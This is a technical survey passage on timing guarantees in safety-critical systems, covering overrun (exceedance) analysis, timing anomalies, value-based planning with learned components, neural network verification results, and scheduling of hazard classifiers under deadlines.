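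Other researchers use probabilities to reserve less time in the first place. In *Probabilistic Real-Time Scheduling and its Possible Link to Mixed-Criticality Systems*, Von der Brüggen, Bozhko and colleagues calculate the probability of a missed deadline for tasks whose execution times fall into several modes. In the same Schloss Dagstuhl volume, Takahashi, Yano and Azumi divide a computation into small groups of steps and limit the probability that more than one step in a group overruns. Each group then needs less reserved time than the sum of its steps' worst-case times, and in experiments on synthetic tasks the method needed up to 36% fewer processor cores. The limit is sound only if it allows for causes that slow several steps at once, such as competition for memory.

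### How 3 milliseconds of overrun become 45 milliseconds of delay

If a system has no mode switch and does not stop tasks that exceed their limits, an overrun delays whatever comes next. The effect is usually small and proportional to the overrun. Zini and colleagues developed *exceedance analysis* to find the exceptions. They illustrate the problem with three tasks on one processor.

| Task | Starts every | Deadline | Nominal execution time |
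|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 50 ms | 50 ms | 12 ms |
| Medium priority | 80 ms | 80 ms | 30 ms |
| Low priority | 200 ms | 200 ms | 26 ms, 25 ms and 10 ms |

The low-priority task consists of three *non-preemptive segments*, which no other task can interrupt once they have started. Between segments, any waiting task of higher priority runs first. The other two tasks each consist of one such segment.

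The next table shows what happens when all three tasks start together. In the right-hand column, three runs each take 1 millisecond longer than their nominal time: the first run of the medium-priority task, the first segment of the low-priority task and the second run of the high-priority task.

| Work | Nominal times (ms) | With 3 ms of overrun (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| High priority, first run | 0–12 | 0–12 |
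| Medium priority, first run | 12–42 | 12–43 |
| Low priority, first segment | 42–68 | 43–70 |
| High priority, second run | 68–80 | 70–83 |
| Medium priority, second run | 80–110 | 83–113 |
| High priority, third run | 110–122 | 113–125 |
| Low priority, second segment | 122–147 | 125–150 |
| High priority, fourth run | later | 150–162 |
| Medium priority, third run | later | 162–192 |
| Low priority, third segment | 147–157 | 192–202 |

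With nominal times, the low-priority task's last segment starts at 147 milliseconds. The high-priority task becomes ready again at 150 but has to wait, so the low-priority task finishes at 157. Overruns of 1 and 2 milliseconds delay its completion to 158 and 159. With an overrun of 3 milliseconds, the last segment has not started when the high-priority task becomes ready at 150, so the high-priority task runs first. While it runs, the medium-priority task becomes ready at 160 and also runs before the last segment. The low-priority task is therefore delayed by 3 + 12 + 30 = 45 milliseconds, finishes at 202 and misses its deadline.

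After 2 milliseconds of total overrun, the task still had 41 milliseconds to spare, but one more millisecond of overrun used up all 41. The largest individual overrun was 1 millisecond, which an engineer might dismiss as noise.

### Finding the jumps

To calculate the worst response for any amount of overrun, Zini and colleagues treat the overrun as an additional task. For a total overrun of e milliseconds, the start S of the low-priority task's last segment is the smallest solution of

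S = 51 + 12 × (⌊S/50⌋ + 1) + 30 × (⌊S/80⌋ + 1) + e

The 51 milliseconds are the length of the low-priority task's first two segments. The brackets indicate rounding down, and each term in parentheses is the number of times a higher-priority task has started by time S. Without overrun, S is 147, and adding the last segment gives the response time of 157. The engineer does not need to know which tasks overran, because the formula includes only the total overrun.

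As e grows, the response time mostly grows by the same amount, with jumps at 3, 11 and 39 milliseconds.

| Total overrun (ms) | Worst response time (ms) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 157 |
| 2 | 159 |
| 3 | 202 |
| 10 | 209 |
| 11 | 222 |
| 38 | 249 |
| 39 | 292 |

With an overrun of 11 milliseconds, the last segment also has to wait for the high-priority run that starts at 200. With an overrun of 39 milliseconds, it has to wait for the medium-priority run that starts at 240 and then for the high-priority run that starts at 250.

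In a real system, the natural unit is one processor cycle. At 200 megahertz, 39 milliseconds is 7.8 million cycles, and trying every value would take too long. Zini and colleagues' algorithm uses the fact that each extra millisecond of overrun adds at least 1 millisecond to the worst response time. If the response time grows by exactly as much as the overrun between two values, it cannot jump between them, so the algorithm can skip that interval.

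For example, between overruns of 0 and 8 milliseconds, the response time rises by 50, from 157 to 207, so the interval must contain a jump. The algorithm halves the interval and rules out the half from 4 to 8, where the response time rises by only 4. From 0 to 4 it rises by 46. Halving again leaves the interval from 2 to 4, and a final check finds the jump at 3. If an interval contains no jump, the algorithm tries the next one, doubling the length each time. It stops after a set number of unsuccessful attempts, so it could miss a later jump, although the researchers saw no such case with their default settings.

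An engineer can't easily act on a jump at 3 milliseconds without knowing how it could arise, so the researchers also built a tool that generates an example schedule for each jump. The engineer can specify which execution-time estimates to trust, how much each task can overrun, and whether many tasks overrun slightly, as they might when several compete for memory, or a few overrun by a lot.

### Results for automotive workloads

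Zini and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,600 task sets generated from an automotive benchmark and on several thousand other synthetic sets. It was far faster than trying every value. In one group of sets with 25 non-preemptive tasks, trying every value found at most one jump per task in five minutes, while the algorithm found more than 700 jumps on average. These counts are a poor measure of danger, because many of the jumps may require overruns that will never happen. The automotive benchmark also shows that jumps can occur without non-preemptive segments. Its tasks can interrupt each other at any time, and a task that runs a little longer can still be unfinished when more urgent work arrives.

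Zini and colleagues also analysed one of the four processor cores in the WATERS 2017 industrial challenge, which models car software. With the maximum execution times in the specification, the tasks on this core need more than 100% of its capacity. The researchers used 90% of those maxima as nominal times, which is just low enough for every task to meet its deadline, and then calculated how much overrun each task could tolerate. The table shows five of the seven tasks, each of which must finish before its next start.

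| Task | Starts every | Overrun that can cause a miss | Slowdown needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | 2 ms | 1.636 ms | 450% |
| 2 | 5 ms | 3.071 ms | 159% |
| 3 | 20 ms | 3.591 ms | 22% |
| 5 | 100 ms | 3.929 ms | 4.1% |
| 7 (least urgent) | 1,000 ms | 38.542 ms | 4.0% |

The last column gives the more useful comparison. Task 5 can tolerate slightly more overrun than task 3, but that overrun can build up over 100 milliseconds instead of 20. In that time, the processor has about 96 milliseconds of work to do before task 5 finishes. Task 5 is safe if every execution slows down by less than 4.1%, but it can miss its deadline if all of this work takes 4.1% longer.

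A slowdown of 4% is plausible, since the maxima in the specification are 11% above the nominal times and neither figure includes delays from other cores sharing the same memory. A deadline miss would still require many slow executions to coincide with an unfavourable pattern of starts. Allowing tasks to queue their inputs helps some of them. If task 3 can keep three activations waiting, it tolerates a slowdown of 114%, but even with six waiting, task 5 tolerates only 12.6%. After task 5 narrowly misses a deadline, the core may need another 80 milliseconds to catch up, assuming no further overruns.

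Exceedance analysis does not limit how large an overrun can be, so the engineer has to choose a size beyond which overruns are too unlikely to consider. Zini and colleagues call this a judgement based on experience, safety and business goals. The choice still excludes some overruns, but it is better informed than ignoring all of them, because the engineer knows what happens up to the chosen size. The analysis also cannot rule out permanent overload, in which the processor never catches up, although the average execution times in the case study are low enough to prevent it.

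### When finishing early causes a delay

The analysis applies to a single processor, or to several cores if each task always runs on the same one. When tasks on different cores depend on each other, a task can cause a delay by finishing early. *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) traces research on these *timing anomalies* back to Graham, who described them for multiprocessor scheduling in 1966.

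Suppose that jobs A and D run on one core, jobs B and C run on another, and each job runs to completion once it starts. B can start when A has finished and takes 4 milliseconds. C can start at 3 milliseconds and takes 2. D needs the result of C and takes 5. If A takes 4 milliseconds, C runs from 3 to 5, B follows it, and D finishes at 10. If A takes only 2 milliseconds, B runs from 2 to 6, C runs from 6 to 8, and D finishes at 13. Finishing A 2 milliseconds earlier therefore delays the last result by 3 milliseconds. A simulation that used the longest duration of every job would miss this case.

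Analyses can allow for anomalies by assuming the greatest possible interference, but the resulting bounds are often very loose. Some schedulers avoid anomalies, for example by holding back job B until C has run. *Eliminating Timing Anomalies in Scheduling Periodic Segmented Self-Suspending Tasks with Release Jitter* (Lin, Günzel and colleagues, 2024) addresses tasks that pause between segments. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) concerns the total delay along a chain of tasks.

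A related approach changes a reference schedule while the system runs, but only if no job finishes later than it would have in the reference. Willemsen and colleagues worked out in 2025 when this is possible, and Prosa's *Transfer Schedulability for Ideal Uniprocessors* contains computer-checked proofs of their conditions for a single processor. However, if the reference schedule uses nominal execution times, its finishing times no longer hold once a task runs longer than its nominal time.

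Exceedance analysis does not yet cover all of these systems. In their conference slides, Zini and colleagues name tasks that pause and tasks that lock shared data as possible extensions. The *Publications* page of one team member, Brandenburg, lists no such extension up to May 2026. It does list LiME (2025), a tool that extracts models of real-time tasks from Linux systems and could make the inputs for this kind of analysis easier to obtain.

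### What spare time shows about resilience

The low-priority task in the three-task example has a nominal response time of 157 milliseconds and a deadline of 200 milliseconds. It can miss that deadline after 3 milliseconds of overrun, or if everything runs 2.1% slower. An engineer who looked only at the response time and deadline would expect it to tolerate 43 milliseconds of overrun, or a 27% slowdown.

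The large reserve comes from the protected last segment, which starts just before more urgent work arrives. If higher-priority tasks could interrupt the low-priority task at any point, its nominal response time would be 199 milliseconds. The engineer would see a reserve of 1 millisecond, which is also the largest overrun the task could tolerate. The two designs are about equally fragile, even though the one with the protected segment has a much larger reserve.

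Spare time is therefore an upper limit on the overrun a task can tolerate. Each millisecond of overrun can delay the result by at least a millisecond, so a task with 1 millisecond to spare is not guaranteed to meet its deadline after an overrun of 2. A task with 43 milliseconds to spare may or may not meet its deadline after an overrun of 3, depending on what other work arrives in the meantime. The tolerable overrun can also be close to the spare time. In the WATERS case study, the figures for task 2 imply a nominal response time of 1.2 milliseconds and spare time of 3.8 milliseconds, and the task can miss its deadline after an overrun of 3.1 milliseconds.

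Spare time seen in tests is even weaker evidence, because the tests may never have included the worst pattern of task starts. Zini and colleagues warn that response times based on nominal values can look reliable enough in testing to give engineers a false sense of safety. In the three-task example, tests with up to 2 milliseconds of overrun would show only small, proportional delays, with no sign of the jump at 3 milliseconds.

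## Proofs of safety when a learned component's value is uncertain

The proofs described so far concern time and assume that a task that finishes has done its job. A learned component, however, can finish on time and still achieve too little. Agrawal and colleagues (2020) show how a system can use such components to save time and still be certain of achieving enough, provided each component has a proved minimum value.

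### A computation in stages

The model describes a computation as a fixed sequence of stages. For each stage, the designer supplies several implementations, some learned and some conventional, and the system runs exactly one of them. Each implementation always delivers at least its *guaranteed value*, delivers at least its *typical value* except in pathological executions, and never takes longer than its worst-case duration. The computation is correct if the total value from all stages reaches a target. After each stage, the system measures the value obtained so far and chooses the next implementation. It must always reach the target, and it should finish as early as possible.

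The numbers in this example come from Agrawal and colleagues. Suppose a car has to check at least 10 sections of road for traffic before it pulls out. It first scans the road, then runs a follow-up check on sections the scan did not cover. The value is the number of sections it has checked reliably, and time is measured in milliseconds.

| Implementation | Guaranteed value | Typical value | Longest duration |
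|---|---|---|---|
| Slow scan | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| Quick scan | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Slow follow-up | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| Medium follow-up | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Quick follow-up | 3 | 6 | 10 |

A design can guarantee the target only if the largest guaranteed values of all stages add up to at least the target. Here they add up to 6 + 7 = 13, which is enough. (The paper's main formula gives this condition correctly, but a later passage prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

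### The safety check

Before each stage, the system works out which implementations it may run. An implementation is safe if

v + Δ ≥ x

where x is the value still needed, v is the implementation's guaranteed value, and Δ is the most that all later stages together can guarantee. Before the scan, x is 10 and Δ is 7, because the slow follow-up guarantees 7 sections. The slow scan passes with 6 + 7 = 13 and the quick scan with 4 + 7 = 11, so the car may use either.

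This check is enough to keep the whole computation safe. After a safe implementation has run, the value still needed is at most x − v, which the check ensured is no more than Δ. The next stage therefore has at least one safe implementation, the one with the largest guaranteed value. After the last stage Δ is zero, so no more value is needed.

The check uses guaranteed values, not typical ones. If the quick scan covers 6 sections, 4 remain. The quick follow-up typically covers 6 but is guaranteed to cover only 3, so the car may not use it.

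### Planning for the worst case or the typical case

When several implementations are safe, the system needs a rule for choosing among them. Worst-case planning minimises the duration that the system can guarantee in every run. Typical-case planning minimises the duration that it can guarantee in every typical run. Agrawal and colleagues calculate both by working backwards from the last stage:

W(i, x) = smallest value of c + W(i + 1, x − v)

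T(i, x) = smallest value of c + T(i + 1, x − t)

W(i, x) is the shortest time in which the system is guaranteed to obtain the value x from stage i onwards, and T(i, x) is the equivalent for typical runs. In both formulas, the system compares only the safe implementations of stage i. Each has a longest duration c, a guaranteed value v and a typical value t. W and T are zero once the last stage is over and the target is reached.

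The formulas differ only in how much value they expect from the current stage. For the car, they lead to these total durations:

| First step | Scan delivers only its guaranteed value | Scan delivers its typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Slow scan | 30 + 20 = 50 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Quick scan | 10 + 50 = 60 | 10 + 20 = 30 |

Worst-case planning compares the figures in the middle column and starts with the slow scan, which guarantees a result within 50 milliseconds. Typical-case planning compares the figures in the last column and starts with the quick scan, so a typical run takes 30 milliseconds. If the quick scan covers only 4 or 5 sections, the car has to use the slow follow-up, and the run takes 60 milliseconds. The car checks at least 10 sections in every case.

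Agrawal and colleagues prove that no other strategy can guarantee a shorter time for all typical runs without advance knowledge of what each stage will deliver. In their formal statement of this result, they write table W where they evidently mean T. In the example, W would give 50 milliseconds for typical runs, although the quick scan guarantees 30.

An inaccurate typical value wastes time but does not affect correctness, just as a wrong estimate of the usual delay on a road cannot make a vehicle late in rapid routing. If the quick scan falls short in one run out of ten, the average duration rises from 30 to 33 milliseconds. An inaccurate guaranteed value is dangerous, because if the quick scan covers only 2 sections, even the slow follow-up is guaranteed to cover only 7 of the remaining 8.

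Comparing durations leaves out a practical advantage of worst-case planning, which is that it needs no measurement during the run. The designer can fix the sequence of slow scan and medium follow-up in advance, and that sequence guarantees 10 sections. Typical-case planning works only if the car can measure how many sections the scan has actually covered.

### How much calculation the plan needs

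Finding the best plan is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient method for every instance could be used to solve a large family of hard problems efficiently. Agrawal and colleagues show this with the multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which the task is to pick one item from each of several groups so that the total profit is high enough and the total weight is low enough. Each group corresponds to a stage and each item to an implementation, whose value is the item's profit and whose duration is the item's weight. An algorithm that always found the fastest plan would therefore solve every knapsack problem of this kind. The proof sets typical and guaranteed values equal, so it applies to both kinds of planning.

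In practice the calculation is often manageable. The number of steps is proportional to m × n × V, where m is the number of implementations per stage, n the number of stages and V the target. Ten stages with five implementations each and a target of 1,000 require about 50,000 steps. Measuring value more finely makes the calculation harder. A scale a thousand times finer raises the target to a million and the number of steps to 50 million. The designer can do the calculation before the system goes into service, so during a run the system only looks up the next choice in a table.

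### Adding a deadline

Agrawal and colleagues aim to minimise duration but set no limit on it. To extend their example, suppose the car must finish its check within 55 milliseconds, because after that the traffic will have moved too far for the scan to be useful.

The typical-case plan is then unsafe. It takes 30 milliseconds in a typical run, but 60 if the quick scan falls short. By the time the car discovers the shortfall, it has no follow-up that is both thorough enough and fast enough. The original safety check does not prevent this, because it considers only value. A second check is necessary:

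time used so far + c + W(i + 1, x − v) ≤ 55

For the slow scan, the sum is 0 + 30 + 20 = 50, and for the quick scan it is 0 + 10 + 50 = 60. The car must therefore start with the slow scan. If that scan covers 7 sections, as it typically does, the quick follow-up is enough for the other 3, and the run takes 40 milliseconds. This is the best safe plan, but a typical run takes 10 milliseconds longer than it would under the plan the car would have used without the deadline.

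The quick scan is safe again if the deadline is 60 milliseconds or more, but no plan can guarantee both the value and the time if the deadline is below 50 milliseconds. For longer computations, the planner needs a table entry for every combination of stage, remaining value and remaining time, so longer deadlines also require more calculation.

A proof that the system always reaches its target value therefore doesn't prove that it does so in time. Many systems that use learned components, such as cars and drones, must do both. If a designer applies the original method to these systems unchanged, a rare low value could cause a missed deadline.

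### Simulated savings

To measure how much time typical-case planning saves, Agrawal and colleagues simulated artificial computations. Each stage offered a conventional implementation and a learned one. The learned implementation had the lower guaranteed value, but its typical value was 2 to 10 times as high as that guarantee. The conventional implementation's typical and guaranteed values were the same. For each setting, they generated 100 computations at random and compared typical-case planning with worst-case planning and three simple rules. All the methods chose only among safe implementations and adapted their choices to the values obtained.

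The table covers the 20 published settings, which differ in the number of stages and in how demanding the target was. A figure of 1.5 means a method took 50% longer on average than typical-case planning.

| Method | Duration relative to typical-case planning |
|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | 1.17 to 1.78 |
| Choose the largest guaranteed value | 2.24 to 6.15 |
| Choose the shortest duration | 4.79 to 6.52 |
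| Choose the most typical value per unit of time | 1.01 to 1.14 |

Worst-case planning was 17% to 78% slower. The last rule came within 14% of the best result in every setting and needs no tables.

These figures favour typical-case planning, because every simulated implementation delivered exactly its typical value. They do not cover atypical runs, in which the example car would need 60 milliseconds instead of 50. The exact percentages are also uncertain. One setting, with five stages and a target at 80% of the maximum, appears in both published tables, but worst-case planning was 78% slower in one and 53% slower in the other. Results from a sample of 100 computations can therefore vary considerably by chance. Agrawal and colleagues call their evaluation "brief and somewhat cursory" and plan to repeat it with workloads modelled on real learned components.

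The ranking of the simple rules also depends on the workload. The earlier *Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components* (Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues, 2020) simulated computations with ten stages and five implementations per stage. Choosing the implementation with the shortest typical duration performed almost as well as full typical-case planning. Choosing the one with the most value per unit of time did poorly in workloads where slower implementations also delivered more value, because the ratio was nearly the same for all of them. A designer therefore has to try the rules on the intended application, although a poor choice would make the system slower, not unsafe.

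The earlier study also varied values and durations from run to run and used their averages as the typical figures. In the workloads with symmetric variation, an implementation fell short of its typical value about half the time. Planning with these figures still saved a lot of time compared with always choosing the largest guaranteed value. Typical values can therefore be useful even when they are unreliable, as long as safety does not depend on them.

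### What a guaranteed value has to cover

Agrawal and colleagues call for proven lower bounds on the value of learned components and see no way to use the components safely without them. They suggest deriving these bounds by static analysis under pessimistic assumptions.

*Neural network verification* comes closest to supplying such limits. A verification tool takes a network, a range of inputs and a property the output should have. It tries either to prove that every input in the range produces an output with that property or to find a *counterexample*, an input that does not. It often runs out of time before doing either.

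Most tools calculate how far the output can vary when the inputs vary. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two parts of the network each pass it on unchanged, and the last part subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0. A simple tool that tracks only the range of each number has to allow for 1 − 0 and 0 − 1, so it reports an output between −1 and 1. This range is correct but loose, like many estimates of worst-case execution time. If the tool splits the input range at 0.5, it reports an output between −0.5 and 0.5 for each half. More splitting gives tighter limits but creates more cases to check. The leading tools track relationships between the numbers as well as their ranges, and process many cases at once on graphics processors.

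In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) used this approach to calculate something very close to a guaranteed value. They studied networks that locate a runway in an aircraft's camera image and draw a box around it. They measured quality by dividing the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes by the total area the two boxes cover, which gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not overlap.

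Their method calculates how far each edge of the predicted box can move when the image changes slightly, then finds the worst box those edges could form. If the correct box measures 10 by 10 and each edge of the predicted box can lie up to 1 unit inside it, the worst box measures 8 by 8. The quality is therefore at least 64/100 = 0.64, above the researchers' threshold of 0.5. If each edge can lie up to 2 units inside, the worst box measures 6 by 6 and the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.36.

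This is a sound lower limit on the answer's usefulness, as the planning model requires, but it applies only to small variations of images whose correct box is known. The runway tests used 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather and a small network that processed them at 256 by 256 pixels. The random noise changed each pixel value by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about half of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

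### What verification tools could prove in 2026

Verification tools can now handle much larger networks. Their developers compare them in an annual competition, which drew eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. The 2026 results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, performed on seven of the 30 sets of tasks. A network's parameters are the numbers it learns in training.

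| Network and property | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance: advice satisfies ten rules | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Control systems: safety holds in every state within set limits | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part: estimate responds correctly to sensor readings | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
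| VGG-16 image classifier: small pixel changes do not alter the answer | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector: small changes do not hide the object | Not clearly stated | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers: small changes do not alter the answer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition: small changes do not alter the answer | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

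The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change, for a network with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the tasks for transformers a thousandth of that size. For the traffic-sign networks, it proved no properties and found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 tasks.

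The proofs for collision avoidance and control systems are the most useful to a planner because they cover whole ranges of situations. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and the control systems have two to six, so an engineer can write down which combinations matter and what the network should do in each. A camera image has thousands of inputs, and nobody can list all the combinations of pixels that show a pedestrian. The image tasks therefore test only whether small changes to particular pictures would alter the network's answer.

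In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argued that this lack of a specification is one of the main obstacles to proofs about learned components. They also argued that formal analysis could not handle large networks. The VGG-16 results weaken that second argument, but a faster tool cannot supply the missing specification.

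Even for known pictures, verification leaves many answers unproved. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. On a standard test set of small photographs, one of these networks classified 83.5% correctly. The verification tool could prove that the answer would stay correct under small changes for 66.0% of the pictures, and it timed out after 1,000 seconds per picture on another 6.6%. A wider version classified slightly more pictures correctly (85.4%), but the proved share fell to 60.3%.

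If a wrong classification has no value, the guaranteed value of these networks is zero. The planning model requires a minimum value that holds in every execution, and the network misclassifies about one in six pictures even when they are unaltered. A proof for 66% of the test pictures does not raise that minimum, because the next picture in service may resemble one of the other 34%.

### Larger networks and weaker guarantees

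Designers can also build a network so that the proof requires little extra work. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this for image classifiers with one to two billion parameters. No layer of the network can increase the distance between two inputs, so the final output cannot change by more than the image does. If the output is 0.8 above the threshold between two answers, a change to the image smaller than 0.8 cannot alter the result.

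The method calculates distance by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. In an image with 150,528 values, a distance of 1 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.0026. If the values run from 0 to 1, this is less than one brightness step. Fog, glare or a dirty lens would change the image far more. The method has produced proofs for networks thousands of times larger than most in the competition, but each proof covers only tiny changes to a given image.

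*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) obtains tighter limits by running the network on a sample of inputs. The limits hold with a stated confidence, such as 99%, and the changes they cover can be up to 3.6 times larger than with a comparable method whose limits are certain. A planner could use such a limit as a typical value, but using it as the guaranteed value would bring back the risk the safety check is meant to remove, because a 1% chance of error is high for a function that runs many times a second.

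### Errors in the proof and in the running program

A sound method can still produce a wrong answer if the tool that implements it has a bug. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. One tool accounted for 955 of these failures, largely because of a late programming error.

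A false proof is especially hard to detect because the competition's organisers usually notice it only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, while the winner proved 123. The designers of these tasks had removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues include the designers' warning that the tasks may not reveal unsound tools. ACT's 77 additional proofs may be correct, but the competition offers little evidence either way. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

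The program in the car may also differ from the network in the proof. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verification tools analyse a network that calculates with exact numbers, whereas computers round, which makes the order of operations matter. In a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Processors that run many operations in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

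To show that this can invalidate a proof, Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verification tools they tested were vulnerable. These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and in an ordinary network rounding would mainly matter for inputs close to the boundary between two answers. But an engineer who relies on a guaranteed value has to show that the guarantee holds for the installed program. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known maximum rounding error, as a possible solution.

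### Planning with a guaranteed value of zero

The planning model still works if a learned component guarantees nothing, but the other components then have to guarantee more. If the quick scan had a guaranteed value of 0 instead of 4, its safety check would give 0 + 7 = 7, which is less than 10, so the car would not be allowed to use the scan. The designer could make the scan safe again by adding a very thorough follow-up that guarantees all 10 sections in 70 milliseconds. A typical run would still take 30 milliseconds, but the longest would take 80 milliseconds, which rules out this design if the deadline is 55 milliseconds.

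This arrangement needs no proof about the learned component's value, but it needs a fallback that can do the whole job alone. That is realistic for some tasks, such as driving off from a stop, where a car can stay where it is if its system cannot determine whether the road is clear. But Bensalem and colleagues note that designers turn to machine learning partly because they cannot program the function any other way. If the only reliable way to recognise a pedestrian were another neural network, the fallback would have the same problem as the component it replaces.

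The fallback also helps only if the system detects that the fallback is needed. Suppose the quick scan reliably checks 4 sections but reports 6, because the network has classified 2 sections containing cyclists as empty. The car calculates that 4 sections remain and runs the medium follow-up, which checks 4. After 30 milliseconds, the car has recorded all 10 sections as checked and pulls out, although it has reliably checked only 8.

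## Proofs and simulations for classifiers under a deadline

A single network might mistake a cyclist for empty road, so a designer can have several different detectors check the same stretch. Running all of them every time is slow, so the vehicle needs a plan for which detectors to run, in what order, and when to stop. *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Griffin, 2022) develops such a plan for a vehicle that repeatedly checks the path ahead.

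### Running detectors until little doubt remains

Each detector returns either "hazard" or "clear". If it returns "hazard", the vehicle stops as quickly as it safely can. If it returns "clear", it also returns an *uncertainty*, the probability that it has overlooked a hazard. The vehicle multiplies the uncertainties of all the detectors it has run and drives on once the product is low enough. If the deadline comes first, an emergency program takes over and may stop the vehicle. Baruah and colleagues count this as a failure, so the plan must prevent it as long as every detector stays within its limits.

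Each detector has one limit for all circumstances and another for typical ones, as in the work of Agrawal and colleagues on value. Here a low number is good, and the numbers are multiplied instead of added. The example has three detectors.

| Detector | Duration | Worst-case uncertainty | Typical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Medium | 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Slow | 4 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

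Suppose the target is 10⁻⁸ and the vehicle always runs the detectors in the order listed in the table. In a typical run, the fast and medium detectors together reach 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹, so the check ends after 5 time units. If both return their worst-case uncertainties, the product is 10⁻⁷, which misses the target, so the vehicle also has to run the slow detector and the check takes 9 time units.

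The vehicle can shorten its longest run by checking the fast detector's result before choosing the next detector. If the fast detector returns 10⁻⁴ or less, the medium detector is enough even at its worst, because 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. If not, the vehicle runs the slow detector, and 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ also gives 10⁻⁸. A typical run still takes 5, but the longest takes 6 instead of 9.

As in the value model, the vehicle may run a detector only if it could still reach the target after a worst-case result, but here it must also be able to do so in the remaining time. With a deadline of 6, the vehicle may not start with the medium detector, because only the fast one would fit into the 3 time units left and the two together guarantee only 10⁻⁷. The best order also depends on the target. In the paper's own version of the example, with a target of 10⁻⁹ and a deadline of 8, the best plan starts with the slow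 detector.

The designer calculates the plan in advance. It has a main order and, for each detector in it, a backup order in case that detector falls short of its typical limit. The calculation time grows exponentially with the number of detectors, from less than a second for 10 to about 15 minutes for 20. In simulations with 3 to 20 detectors, the typical run took less than half as long as under the best fixed plan for most numbers of detectors. Baruah and colleagues drew the detectors' properties at random because they found no convincing evidence for a more realistic choice, so the saving for real detectors could be quite different. Even in the least favourable cases they found, their plan did at least as well as the fixed one if detectors returned worst-case results less than 45% of the time.

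### When two detectors share a camera

Multiplying the uncertainties is correct only if the detectors fail independently, as Baruah and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the fast and medium detectors use the same camera, and low sun blinds it for one hazard in a million. Both detectors return "clear" with their usual uncertainties. Their individual figures of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ can still be right, because each detector misses many more hazards for other reasons. But the probability that both miss the same hazard is at least 10⁻⁶, which is a thousand times the calculated 10⁻⁹ and a hundred times the target.

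Without any assumption about dependence, the designer knows only that a group of detectors cannot jointly miss more hazards than its best member does alone. For all three detectors, this guarantees a limit of 10⁻⁵, the slow detector's figure. The proof that the vehicle reaches 10⁻⁸ therefore depends mostly on the assumption of independence.

If the slow detector uses a laser scanner, the designer could pair it with the fast detector in every run. The check would then always take 6, and low sun would no longer affect both detectors. But different sensors can still fail together. *Scheduling IDK Classifiers with Arbitrary Dependences to Minimize the Expected Time* gives the example of a barrier that partly hides a vehicle from the camera and also muffles its sound.

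### Hazard classifiers with measured dependence

Later studies measure the dependence between classifiers instead of assuming they are independent. The researchers run every classifier on the same labelled inputs and count how often each combination of answers occurs. With five classifiers there are 32 combinations, and the counts show how many hazards any group of classifiers misses together.

*Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty* (Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, 2023) did this for a military sensor system that must recognise a particular type of vehicle by sound and ground vibration. It used 1,800 samples from a test site, 600 of which contained the target vehicle (the hazard). The table shows five of the paper's seven classifiers, all of them neural networks.

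| Classifier | Input | Longest duration | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound and vibration | 25.1 ms | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| B | Sound and vibration, different training | 23.9 ms | 13.8% | 0.4% |
| C | Sound | 17.6 ms | 36.0% | 2.0% |
| D | Vibration | 16.2 ms | 20.8% | 3.6% |
| E | Sound and vibration, simpler network | 5.3 ms | 18.5% | 2.5% |

The system raises an alarm if any classifier it runs detects the vehicle. If A and E failed independently, they would jointly miss 2.2% of hazards, but they jointly missed 9.0%. If all five classifiers failed independently, they would jointly miss about 0.02% of hazards, or less than one of the 600. They jointly missed 36, or 6%.

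Each additional classifier can catch more hazards, but it takes time and can add false alarms. The researchers therefore looked for the plan that produced the fewest false alarms while meeting a deadline and a limit on missed hazards. They also allowed running times to vary, which the 2022 model did not. In their worked example, the system has 50 milliseconds and may miss at most 8.5% of hazards.

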